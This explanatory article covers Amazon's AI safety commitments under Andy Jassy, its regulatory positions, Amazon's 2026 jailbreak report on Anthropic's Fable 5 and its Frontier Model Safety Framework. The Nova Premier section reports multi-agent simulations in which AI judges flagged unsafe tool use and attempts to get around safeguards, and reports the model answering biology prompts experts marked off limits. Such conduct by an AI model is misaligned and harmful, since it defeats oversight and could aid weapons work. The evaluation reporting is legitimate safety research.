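# Andy Jassy and Amazon's commitments on responsible AI and regulation

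## What did Amazon promise in 2023 and 2024?

Andy Jassy has been chief executive of Amazon since 2021, when he succeeded its founder, Jeff Bezos. Before that he ran Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents computing power and software to other organisations over the internet. Under Jassy, Amazon has made two sets of public promises about artificial intelligence (AI) safety. In July 2023 Amazon and six other companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with President Joe Biden's administration (the White House commitments). In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Amazon and 15 other organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Both sets deal mainly with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

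Amazon develops its own AI models, which were the Titan family in 2023 and are now the Amazon Nova family. The News' *Amazon to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic* reports that Nova has struggled to attract attention. Amazon also sells access to its own and other companies' models through an AWS service called Amazon Bedrock. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a paper Amazon wrote for a British government summit, lists models from Anthropic, AI21 Labs, Stability AI, Cohere and Meta among those on offer at the time. Jassy expects this business to grow. 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026) reports that he predicted on an October 2026 call with investors that six to eight comparable frontier models would coexist within two to three years and that most companies would use several of them.

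Amazon's third role is investor. In April 2026 it announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on top of an earlier $8 billion, with up to $20 billion more tied to commercial milestones. That makes at least $13 billion by June 2026. The real total is probably higher, since Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) reports $10 billion for the second quarter alone. Non-voting stock gives Amazon a share in Anthropic's value but no vote on how Anthropic runs its business. The News reported that Amazon has also said it will invest up to $50 billion in Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

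### The eight White House commitments

The White House announced the commitments on 21 July 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists the other signatories as Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the order of the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), Amazon promised the following:

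1. Amazon will test its models by trying to make them behave harmfully, a practice called red-teaming, and will use independent experts as well as its own staff. The testers must give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, to hacking, to what a system can do once it has tools or controls physical equipment, to a model's capacity to copy itself, and to societal risks such as bias.
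2. Amazon will share information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards. For this it must set up or join a forum that works on common safety standards. Amazon later joined the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.
3. Amazon will protect its unreleased model weights. These are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run or alter the model. Only staff whose jobs require the weights may have access, and Amazon must run a programme to detect insider threats.
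4. Amazon will encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, either by offering bounties or prizes or by opening an existing bug-bounty programme to AI systems.
5. Amazon will develop watermarks or similar methods so that people can tell when audio or images come from an AI system, along with a tool for checking whether a given piece came from Amazon's own. Text falls outside this commitment. So do the default voices of AI assistants, an exemption that fits Amazon's Alexa.
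6. Amazon will publish a report on each significant new model, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. It may hold back details of dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible.
7. Amazon will give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy. It will also "empower" its trust and safety teams and work to protect children.
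8. Amazon will support the development of frontier AI for problems such as climate change, cancer detection and cyber threats, and will support education and training for students and workers.

Some of these promises bind Amazon much more firmly than others. Anyone can check whether a bug-bounty programme covers AI systems. It is much harder to say what would count as failing to empower a team, and commitment 8 is to build more AI, which Amazon already planned to do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the commitments were often worded too vaguely to show what a company must do to meet them. They had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score companies.

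In its statement that day, Amazon described the commitments as consistent with how it already built AI. It pointed to existing measures such as its AI Service Cards, which describe the intended uses and limitations of AWS's AI services.

### Which models the White House commitments cover

Under the July 2023 text, commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 apply only to models that are more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. Commitments 2, 7 and 8 are general and have no such limit. The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. So when Amazon signed, the five limited commitments covered nothing that Amazon or anyone else had released. Amazon itself described the commitments as concerning future models more powerful than any then available.

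Titan's place on that list is a little odd because three months later, in its paper for the British summit, Amazon described the Titan Text models as still in limited preview for selected customers. Amazon also reported that Titan posed no added safety risk compared with a baseline such as access to the internet alone. If Amazon was right, leaving Titan out of scope did little harm. The scope clause matters more for the models that came after Titan.

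Whether the commitments cover those models depends largely on what "current" means. If it refers to the frontier as of July 2023, the threshold stays at about the level of GPT-4, and the leading Nova models almost certainly exceed it. If the frontier moves with the industry, a new model is covered only when it outperforms every other model on the market, which Nova has not done. The list of named models favours the first reading, but the text does not rule out the second.

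In September 2023, when eight more companies signed, the White House changed which models the commitments cover. Under the new text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a model is covered if it is more powerful overall than the most advanced model its own developer has produced. Each new Nova model that is more powerful than Amazon's previous best is therefore covered, however it compares with rivals' models, but a smaller and cheaper Nova model is not. The revision also loosened some duties. Red-teamers had to examine the listed dangers only where these were relevant to a model's capabilities and use, and companies could share information subject to their contractual obligations.

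Amazon signed the July 2023 version of the White House commitments, and neither that text nor the September version makes clear whether the later one replaced it for the original seven companies. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists those that joined in September as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments", which suggests that a single set of promises applied to every company. On a stricter reading, Amazon is responsible only for the version it signed.

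The commitments leave a larger gap around Bedrock. They read as promises by developers about their own models, and neither version sets out a company's duties when it sells a model that someone else made. In practice, this leaves most of the responsibility with the makers. Of the outside suppliers that Amazon listed in October 2023, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and Stability AI had all signed the White House commitments, but AI21 Labs had not. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking the same things of companies with different positions in the AI supply chain, and they recommend separate commitments for each layer. Amazon illustrates the problem because it occupies several layers at once. Neither version covers a company's duties as an investor in other developers, either.

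### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, added a requirement that each company decide in advance what would make it stop. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each signatory to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon's is the Frontier Model Safety Framework.

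The text sets out what such a framework must contain. The company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explains how it chose them, and gives specific examples of situations that would cross them. It then describes the safeguards that will keep a model below the thresholds and the procedure it will follow if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model.

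Promising not to develop a model goes much further than promising not to release it, because a developer can use an unreleased model internally and a thief can steal its weights. The weak point is that Amazon both chooses its thresholds, with input from governments and other trusted parties "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk falls below them. It may also change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons. The signatories promised public transparency about all this, but they may withhold information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would harm them out of proportion to the benefit to society.

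The Seoul definition of frontier AI covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. This includes models that only equal the leaders, which the July 2023 text did not cover. Whether Nova equals the leaders is debatable, but Amazon has in effect conceded that it does. In a report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Amazon credits Nova with "frontier intelligence" and describes evaluating the Nova models against the thresholds in its framework.

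The signatories in Seoul also affirmed a list of current best practices that repeats the eight White House commitments almost item for item. Amazon therefore made most of the same promises twice, but the second time it made them to two foreign governments, and the models covered were defined differently.

### Who spoke for Amazon

Jassy appears in neither announcement. Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of AWS, represented Amazon at the White House in July 2023, according to the attendance list in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. A press photograph in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) shows him there with the other companies' representatives. Amazon named no executive in its own statement.

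Amazon's statement for the AI Seoul Summit came from David Zapolsky, its general counsel and senior vice president for global public policy. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Zapolsky said Amazon was "proud to endorse" the commitments and agreed that companies should be transparent about how they manage the risks of frontier models. Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit* reported that Amazon also had a representative at the summit's virtual session for leaders, but did not name the person. The UK government's official list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names only organisations.

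Jassy's absence means little, because only Anthropic and Inflection sent their overall chief executives to the White House that day. For Seoul, the statements from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also came from legal or policy executives. A better sign of how the White House saw Amazon's place in AI is that Amazon was not among the four companies "at the forefront of AI innovation" whose heads met Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris in May 2023. The White House listed the four as Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

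### Enforcement and the change of administration

Neither set of commitments carries a penalty for breaking it. The Seoul commitments have no legal weight, as AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* (2024) pointed out, and the text creates no outside body to check on the signatories. Some of the White House commitments call for outside oversight but don't specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as the Associated Press noted the day they were announced, in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023). Wang and colleagues add that, apart from the public reporting in commitment 6, the companies never agreed to publish evidence of what they had done. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise.

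Supporters of the Seoul commitments saw them as a beginning. In the UK government's announcement, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the same announcement but said regulation would have to accompany them. The White House had also called its own commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended those commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

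Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024, before any such federal law existed. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories, which by then included Apple, whether they would stick to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president for public policy at AWS, replied for Amazon and wrote of continued collaboration with policymakers and of "necessary safeguards". Kellogg's two sentences closely follow a passage in Amazon's July 2023 statement, but they leave out the reference to the White House and the sentence in which Amazon said it supported the voluntary commitments.

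Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments, which were separate from the order. However, the administration that had asked for the promises and had an interest in seeing them kept was no longer in office. The Seoul commitments never depended on who held office in Washington, and their list of best practices also covers Amazon's eight promises from 2023.

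## What has Jassy said and done about regulating AI?

Jassy made his clearest public statements about regulating AI in 2019, when he still ran AWS, and they concerned facial recognition. AWS was selling Rekognition, a service that compares a face with a collection of others and gives each possible match a confidence score. Its customers included some police forces.

### Facial recognition

At the Code Conference in Arizona on 10 June 2019, Jassy said that the federal government should regulate facial recognition. According to CRN's *Andy Jassy*, he wished it would "hurry up", because otherwise the country would get "50 different laws in 50 different states". He wanted the government to explain how people may use facial recognition, with "real ramifications" for anyone who misused it, and he thought that people who run surveillance should have to disclose it. He said Amazon could offer police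 guidance and free training, but "We can't put people in jail." *Amazon speaks out in favor of regulating facial-recognition technology* (Hellmann, 2019) described Amazon as joining Microsoft and Google in calling for regulation.

The rules Jassy described would fall mostly on the people who use the software, not on the company that sells it. In the meantime, AWS relied on its own conditions. It advised police to ignore any match with less than 99 percent confidence and to treat the rest as one piece of evidence in a human decision, and it said it would cut off customers who broke its terms. When the interviewer asked about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Jassy replied, "Any government department that's following the law, we will serve them" (Saudi Gazette, *Amazon embraces US government business, despite occasional controversy*, 2019). He made following the law the test of which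 agencies Amazon would serve, though he complained the same day that laws governing the software were missing.

He also said at the conference that Amazon would "follow the United States laws", but he was talking about antitrust and whether regulators might force Amazon to spin off AWS, not about AI.

Jassy repeated his call for federal rules that September in *Andy Jassy*, an interview with the documentary programme Frontline. He said it was "completely fair" for people to want more than Amazon's own guidance, but he would not stop selling to police while Congress decided. His main argument was that AWS had received no reports of police misuse in more than two and a half years. This was weak evidence, since he also said Amazon did not know how many police departments used the service. The interviewer, James Jacoby, told him about one department that was not following the 99 percent guidance.

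Frontline reported that Anima Anandkumar, formerly Amazon's principal scientist for AI, had by then signed a letter with dozens of other researchers asking the company to stop these sales. Jassy thought a technology's potential for abuse was no reason to ban it, and he called keeping modern tools from the police "the wrong optimization".

Nine months later, in June 2020, Amazon did roughly what the researchers had asked. After the killing of George Floyd, it announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition, which it extended indefinitely in May 2021. Amazon was therefore willing to voluntarily withhold an AI product from a whole class of customers, despite Jassy's earlier argument against doing so.

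The moratorium covered police use of facial recognition, and the argument over the technology at Amazon continued. In October 2025, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Jassy about Amazon's plan to add it to Ring doorbells that December. Markey (2025) complained that Amazon had declined to tell him in 2019 whether it planned to do so.

### Interviews and shareholder letters since 2023

As chief executive, Jassy has talked about AI mainly as a business opportunity. In December 2023, Jim Cramer of CNBC asked him whether he was in the camp that sees AI as dangerous or the one that sees it as a way to open computing to millions of people. Jassy said nobody could be fully in only one camp. He named poor security and models that hallucinate, or state false things as fact, as dangers. He said Amazon's customers would care about safety, and he warned against throwing "the baby out with the bathwater".

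These are problems a customer would notice in a faulty product. Jassy did not mention regulation or the weapons and hacking risks covered by the White House commitments, which Amazon had signed less than five months earlier.

His letters to shareholders have a similar emphasis. In the 2024 letter, as The Decoder summarised it, security means protecting the sensitive data that customers put into their models. A year later Jassy wrote that generative AI would reinvent "virtually every customer experience we know" and was already saving companies a lot of money. At the annual meeting in May 2025 he called the moment a "very unusual opportunity". *Andy Jassy makes the case for Amazon's extraordinary AI spending* (Del Rey, 2025) reports that investors at the same meeting rejected every shareholder proposal for more oversight and transparency.

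The AI section of the April 2026 letter is long and detailed, but it does not discuss regulation or safety risks. Jassy wrote that he had followed the public debate about AI, which he described as being about whether the technology is overhyped, whether there is a bubble and whether the profits will be attractive. He reported that AWS's AI business was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $15 billion a year, and he defended about $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, writing, "We're not going to be conservative in how we play this." Some of this is to be expected in a letter to investors, although Jassy also used the letter to discuss the history of electricity.

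### Amazon's position on AI law

Other executives, and Amazon's unsigned posts, have been more specific about the law than Jassy. In 2023, in Fox Business' *Amazon Web Services CEO says AI will 'be used for tremendous good'*, AWS CEO Selipsky wanted "appropriate guardrails" against misuse but told policymakers to think about "not stifling innovation". Most of what the company has published since repeats this position at greater length.

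In a 2024 post Amazon asked for a federal approach to AI so that the country could avoid "a patchwork of state regulations". State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year. Jassy had complained in 2019 about 50 different laws on facial recognition, and the post extended that complaint to AI in general. Amazon wanted the federal rules to be "sectoral" and "risk-based", meaning that government should concentrate, sector by sector, on uses of AI that can affect people's health, safety or civil rights, and leave harmless uses largely alone. Amazon named Japan, the UK and Australia as countries with a similar approach and warned against a "one-size-fits-all" alternative, probably a reference to the European Union's AI Act.

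Regulating AI by sector works well for some problems. For example, a medical regulator can deal with a diagnostic tool that makes mistakes. Sector regulation works less well for the severe risks that the Seoul commitments address, because a general-purpose model that helps people hack computers does not belong to any one sector.

Amazon supported legislation in that post. It wrote that it was committed to developing AI responsibly and that regulation "should require others to do the same". This was an easy position for Amazon to take, since it assumes that Amazon already meets the standard.

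In a July 2024 post for Amazon, Zapolsky, the general counsel, described public fears about AI as "understandable yet still largely abstract" and praised the voluntary commitments as the start of a global consensus. He argued that countries needed to align their policies on responsible AI, partly to protect American prosperity and security. He also said companies should commit to deploying AI responsibly, be open about how they develop it, and share safety information with one another and with governments. He cited more than 70 responsible-AI features and 500 research publications as evidence of Amazon's efforts.

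The Center for AI Policy's *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'* (2024) appeared about a week later. The centre, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety law and was promoting its own draft bill, agreed with the general aim and welcomed steps such as watermarking, but asked what Zapolsky's commitment to responsible deployment consisted of. It argued that shareholders reward executives for dividends, not for keeping informal promises, so the government should set minimum legal standards backed by financial penalties. It wanted independent evaluators to decide whether a company has met those standards, because no company should be "the sole judge in its own case". The centre also said that Amazon was not a uniquely risky company.

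Its criticism of the post is fair, because Zapolsky counted features and papers, which measure effort, and gave no test that Amazon could fail. It is less fair as a criticism of Amazon's whole position in 2024, because the company had also said regulation should bind its competitors.

By June 2025, Steve Schmidt, who heads security for Amazon and AWS, had said that regulation "of any kind" tends to "retard progress", according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Security Chief Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation* (2025). He preferred to let the industry work out the right standards, driven by its customers. Schmidt does not run Amazon's public policy, and he was talking about standards in particular, so his remark may not mark a change in the company's position. But it is hard to reconcile with Jassy urging Washington to move faster.

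Schmidt's reasoning also has a gap. Customers will push a cloud company to protect their data because they suffer if it leaks, but they have much less reason to insist on safeguards against harm to strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack that someone else carries out with an AI model.

### The Fable 5 export controls

Jassy's most consequential intervention so far concerned that kind of harm. In June 2026 he warned the Trump administration about a weakness in an Anthropic model, and within about a day the government restricted the model's release.

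Anthropic had developed a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. From April 2026 it gave access only to selected organisations, so they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar capabilities. Amazon was in the initial group. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers tested it and found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards), which Amazon reported to Anthropic.

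*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Jassy did next. On Thursday 11 June, he mentioned the jailbreak during a previously scheduled call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak but also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

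On Friday the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Soon after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter imposing export controls that required Anthropic to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any foreign national. US rules treat giving a foreigner access as an export even inside the United States, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality. By 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

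The people involved disagree about how this came about. Amazon would neither confirm nor deny that it had spoken to the government about Anthropic. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek a large cloud provider's advice on security risks and that Amazon does not share the details. The story of a chance remark on an unrelated call, which is the version that reflects best on Jassy, comes from people familiar with Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* says Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites another version from Politico, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

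Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that people could get the same results from other public models. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) reports that the company described the flaws exposed by the jailbreak as "minor". A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected. The administration blamed Anthropic for the outcome. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted reluctantly.

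Several outside experts agreed with Anthropic that the order was disproportionate. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the contents and that the researchers had found the model doing legitimate defensive work. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California pointed out to Reuters that the order stopped even Canadian and British employees of Anthropic from doing research. These experts mostly objected to what the government did with the warning. Only Moussouris's comments bear much on whether Amazon should have given it, and she saw the report because Anthropic chose to show it to her.

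It is unclear whether Jassy wanted or expected export controls. Herrera and Nolan do not report that he asked for any, and his reported concern was about every developer's models, which makes it less likely that he wanted an order against one company. Herrera and Nolan do think he almost certainly knew how tense relations were between Anthropic and the administration, which had earlier labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

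Others besides Jassy were also pressing the government. Axios reports calls from at least five other companies, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Jassy's call probably set the timing, but it is much harder to say whether the government would have acted without it.

Amazon had commercial reasons both to keep quiet and to speak. It was a large investor in Anthropic, which had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it earns money when customers use Anthropic's models on AWS. An order that took Anthropic's best models off the market was bad for the investment, the planned share sale and AWS revenue. But Amazon also develops competing models, has agreed to invest in OpenAI, and sells cloud services to the government it was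 advising. On balance, Jassy had more financial reason to keep quiet than to speak, so a plot against a competitor is an unlikely explanation. The report was also consistent with Amazon's 2023 promise to share information about attempts to get round safeguards.

The result was very different from the policy Amazon had asked for. An official told Axios that any future model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration before release, and another person called this a "de-facto licensing regime". This arrangement rested on one department's letter. There was no statute written for AI to support it, and no published standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might now tell the government less about their models. If they do, Jassy's warning will have weakened the kind of information-sharing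 that Amazon says it wants.

Amazon then left Anthropic to negotiate. Talks in Washington had ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access. Under the deal, they would jointly develop a way to judge when a jailbreak is dangerous. An Anthropic executive said the same day that the models should return within days.

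### The call for a slowdown

Three months after the Fable episode, Amazon had to take a position on whether the AI industry should slow down. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to do so. According to 李 (2026), in *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed him, while those of Nvidia and Meta said each company should assess and control its own risks. President Trump called the safety concerns a hoax.

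Amazon made its first public comment on 17 September, through a spokesperson, Tom Parnell, rather than Jassy. In Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026), the company rejects "a choice between progress and safety" and says developers should release models only when they are ready and safe. It did not call for a slowdown. In the fuller text in IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), Parnell says this requires rigorous testing and strong safeguards, and that there are risks if the industry does not do it collectively. He adds that Amazon expects companies to work with governments on suitable protections.

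This put Amazon somewhere between Anthropic and Nvidia. The word "collectively" is a concession that careful testing by one company does not help much if its competitors skip it. That is usually an argument for a rule that binds everyone, but Parnell did not propose one. Nor did Parnell say who should do the testing or what should happen to a model that fails.

Amazon had a financial reason to dislike a slowdown. It was spending about $200 billion in 2026, largely on AI capacity, and Anthropic alone had promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since Microsoft also runs a huge cloud business and supported the call. Amazon's answer also fits Jassy's position since 2019 that the possibility of misuse is a reason for safeguards, not for stopping.

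Matt Garman, who now runs AWS, developed the argument in a blog post on 23 November. He wrote that AI systems need an emergency brake, but only as a last resort, just as a driver normally relies on the ordinary brakes and steering. In *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*, Bensinger (2026) reports that Garman also warned that "hype" about AI safety could distract leaders from building better software. In *'Get the foundation right'*, Moore (2026) describes him as urging companies to deploy AI boldly.

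Garman also wrote that companies earn trust by engineering systems whose results stay under control whatever is running inside them, not by "making promises about our intentions". The Center for AI Policy had made much the same point about promises two years earlier, in response to Zapolsky's praise for voluntary commitments, but it called for legislation rather than engineering.

Jassy recommends that developers stress-test their controls, monitor their models continuously, and never give an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, more permissions than the person operating it. These measures are sensible and protect a company from an agent that misbehaves, but they do little to stop an operator who means harm, which was the danger he raised with Bessent in June.

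## How do Amazon's safety rules work?

Amazon has separate safety rules for the models it builds and the models it sells for other companies. The Frontier Model Safety Framework, which Amazon published for the Paris summit in February 2025, sets out when Amazon will hold back one of its own models because of the harm people could do with it. Customers who use another company's model on Bedrock must follow AWS's usage policies, which mostly regulate the customer.

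### The three thresholds

The Framework defines three Critical Capability Thresholds:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.
- Offensive cyber operations. A model crosses this one if it would enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
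- Automated AI research and development. Here the model must be able to replace human researchers and fully automate the creation and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks, for example by speeding up work on weapons or hacking methods.

For weapons and hacking, the model must also provide "material uplift", meaning that it helps substantially more than internet search and other public tools or research. Amazon gives no numerical threshold for "material". Researchers can measure uplift with a controlled trial in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it.

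These thresholds are high. A model that helped a trained biologist work faster would not cross the weapons threshold, and a model that did most of Amazon's AI research but still needed a few human researchers would not cross the research threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists eleven other companies that have published similar policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave Amazon feedback while Amazon was writing the Framework.

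### From test to decision

Amazon says it tests frontier models during training, before deployment, and again before any major update that could make them meaningfully more capable. It begins with a "maximal capability evaluation" to estimate the most a model can do. If the model reaches the threshold for a dangerous ability, Amazon adds safeguards. Some make that ability harder to use, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. Others protect the model weights from theft. Amazon then runs a "safeguards evaluation" to check that the measures work, and says it will not deploy the model until they do.

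The team that runs the tests must report any crossed threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon's senior leadership approves the safeguards before deployment and reviews the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision". The Framework does not mention Jassy by title, although "senior leadership" could easily include him. It does not require approval from anyone outside Amazon. The senior vice president, having overseen the model's development, presumably wants to release it. The security chief and the lawyers have less reason to hurry, but Amazon does not explain who prevails if they disagree with the senior vice president.

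### Deploying and developing

In the Seoul commitments, Amazon agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot contain. In the Framework, it promises only not to deploy such a model, and one passage says only that the model will not be "publicly deployed". Under that wording, Amazon could keep training a model that had crossed a threshold and use it inside the company.

This difference matters most for automated AI research. If a model could do a company's research, the company would get much of the benefit by running it internally, so much of the danger would arise before any public release. The Framework does not cancel the Seoul promise, and Amazon writes that it will use the Framework to guide development as well as launch decisions, but the only stopping procedure in the Framework is for deployment.

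Amazon also promised to revisit the Framework at least once a year and update it as necessary, which made the first review due by February 2026. In January 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026) still cited the 2025 version. It is unclear whether Amazon has changed it since. Amazon would also keep its promise if it reviewed the Framework and found nothing to change, but that review would leave no public record.

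California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, may require more of Amazon. Under the law, large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to National Law Review. HSF Kramer's *California passes broad safety and transparency law for frontier AI developers* (2025) explains that it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a California State Assembly analysis puts the revenue threshold for these duties at $500 million a year. Amazon easily exceeds the revenue threshold, but it is unclear whether any Nova model exceeds the computing one. If one does, Amazon will have to explain how it governs internal use of its frontier models, which would fill part of the gap in the Framework.

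### The Nova Premier evaluation

Amazon's responsible AI team published its first full evaluation under the Framework in July 2025. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) tested what was then Amazon's most capable model and concluded that it was safe to release. The biology results are the least reassuring.

Nova Premier was clearly better than its predecessor, Nova Pro, at correcting errors in lab procedures, scoring 48 percent to Nova Pro's 34 percent on a set of 108 questions. Nemesys Insights, an outside assessor, then gave Nova Premier 120 biology prompts, and three experts scored each response. The model refused 17 percent of the prompts and partly deflected another 18 percent. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy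 and 6.6 for completeness.

Krishna and colleagues report this as a false-negative rate of 61 percent but do not say what it is a percentage of. The figure would fit if the experts had marked 72 of the 120 prompts as off limits, since 44 is 61 percent of 72. In that case, the model answered most of the questions it should have refused. The rate can't be a percentage of the 78 direct answers, because 44 is 56 percent of 78.

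Nemesys concluded that the model "routinely" displayed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. A model would need other abilities as well to take a non-expert all the way to a weapon. Amazon therefore followed its own rules when it judged the model safe to release. The case also shows how little those rules require below the threshold, because the report describes no new safeguard in response to the 44 answers.

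A more basic weakness is that the study did not measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people can already find. The threshold depends on uplift, but Nemesys scored the model's answers and had no comparison group working from the internet alone. Krishna and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory, and promised more rigorous studies of later models. The expert study also left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

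To test hacking ability, Amazon used 40 public "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a program or decoding a file. Nova Premier knew more about cybersecurity than Nova Pro but was no better at solving the puzzles. Amazon took this as a sign that the extra knowledge had not made the model more dangerous. But in one challenge Amazon's content filters cut the model off before it could finish, and the report attributes several other failures to safety training more than to a lack of skill.

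That is a problem for a test of maximal capability. If the filters are on, a low score may reflect a weak model or a strong one with good filters, and an attacker who gets round the filters would have a much more capable model in the second case. Amazon's own cybersecurity teams also tried to get the model to write malware and find unknown flaws in software. They judged it below the threshold, again citing refusals and filters as evidence. The report names outside reviewers for weapons and AI research but not for hacking, the risk Jassy raised with the government a year later.

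The AI research tests had two parts. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning engineering tasks, Nova Premier could plan, write code and fix some of its mistakes, but did not complete research projects from start to finish. Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which copies of the model worked together or competed while another AI system invented scenarios to provoke unsafe behaviour. AI judges flagged behaviour in 56 percent of the scenarios, compared with 33 percent for Nova Pro. Krishna and colleagues suggest the rate was higher because the newer model is capable of more complex interactions, and report that none of the behaviour crossed a threshold.

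This offers limited reassurance because the judges looked for behavior such as unsafe tool use and attempts to get around safeguards, while the threshold concerns whether a model can automate AI research. A model could misbehave in every scenario without crossing the threshold. All three thresholds measure what a model can do, and none covers a model that acts against its instructions.

METR reviewed the AI research results and agreed that Nova Premier had not crossed the threshold. It rescored the model's work on six RE-Bench tasks and found that every solution either failed to run or was much worse than the reference solution. METR also pointed out that Amazon had left its filters on during the simulations, and recommended repeating some of the tests with them off.

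### What changed with Nova 2.0 Lite

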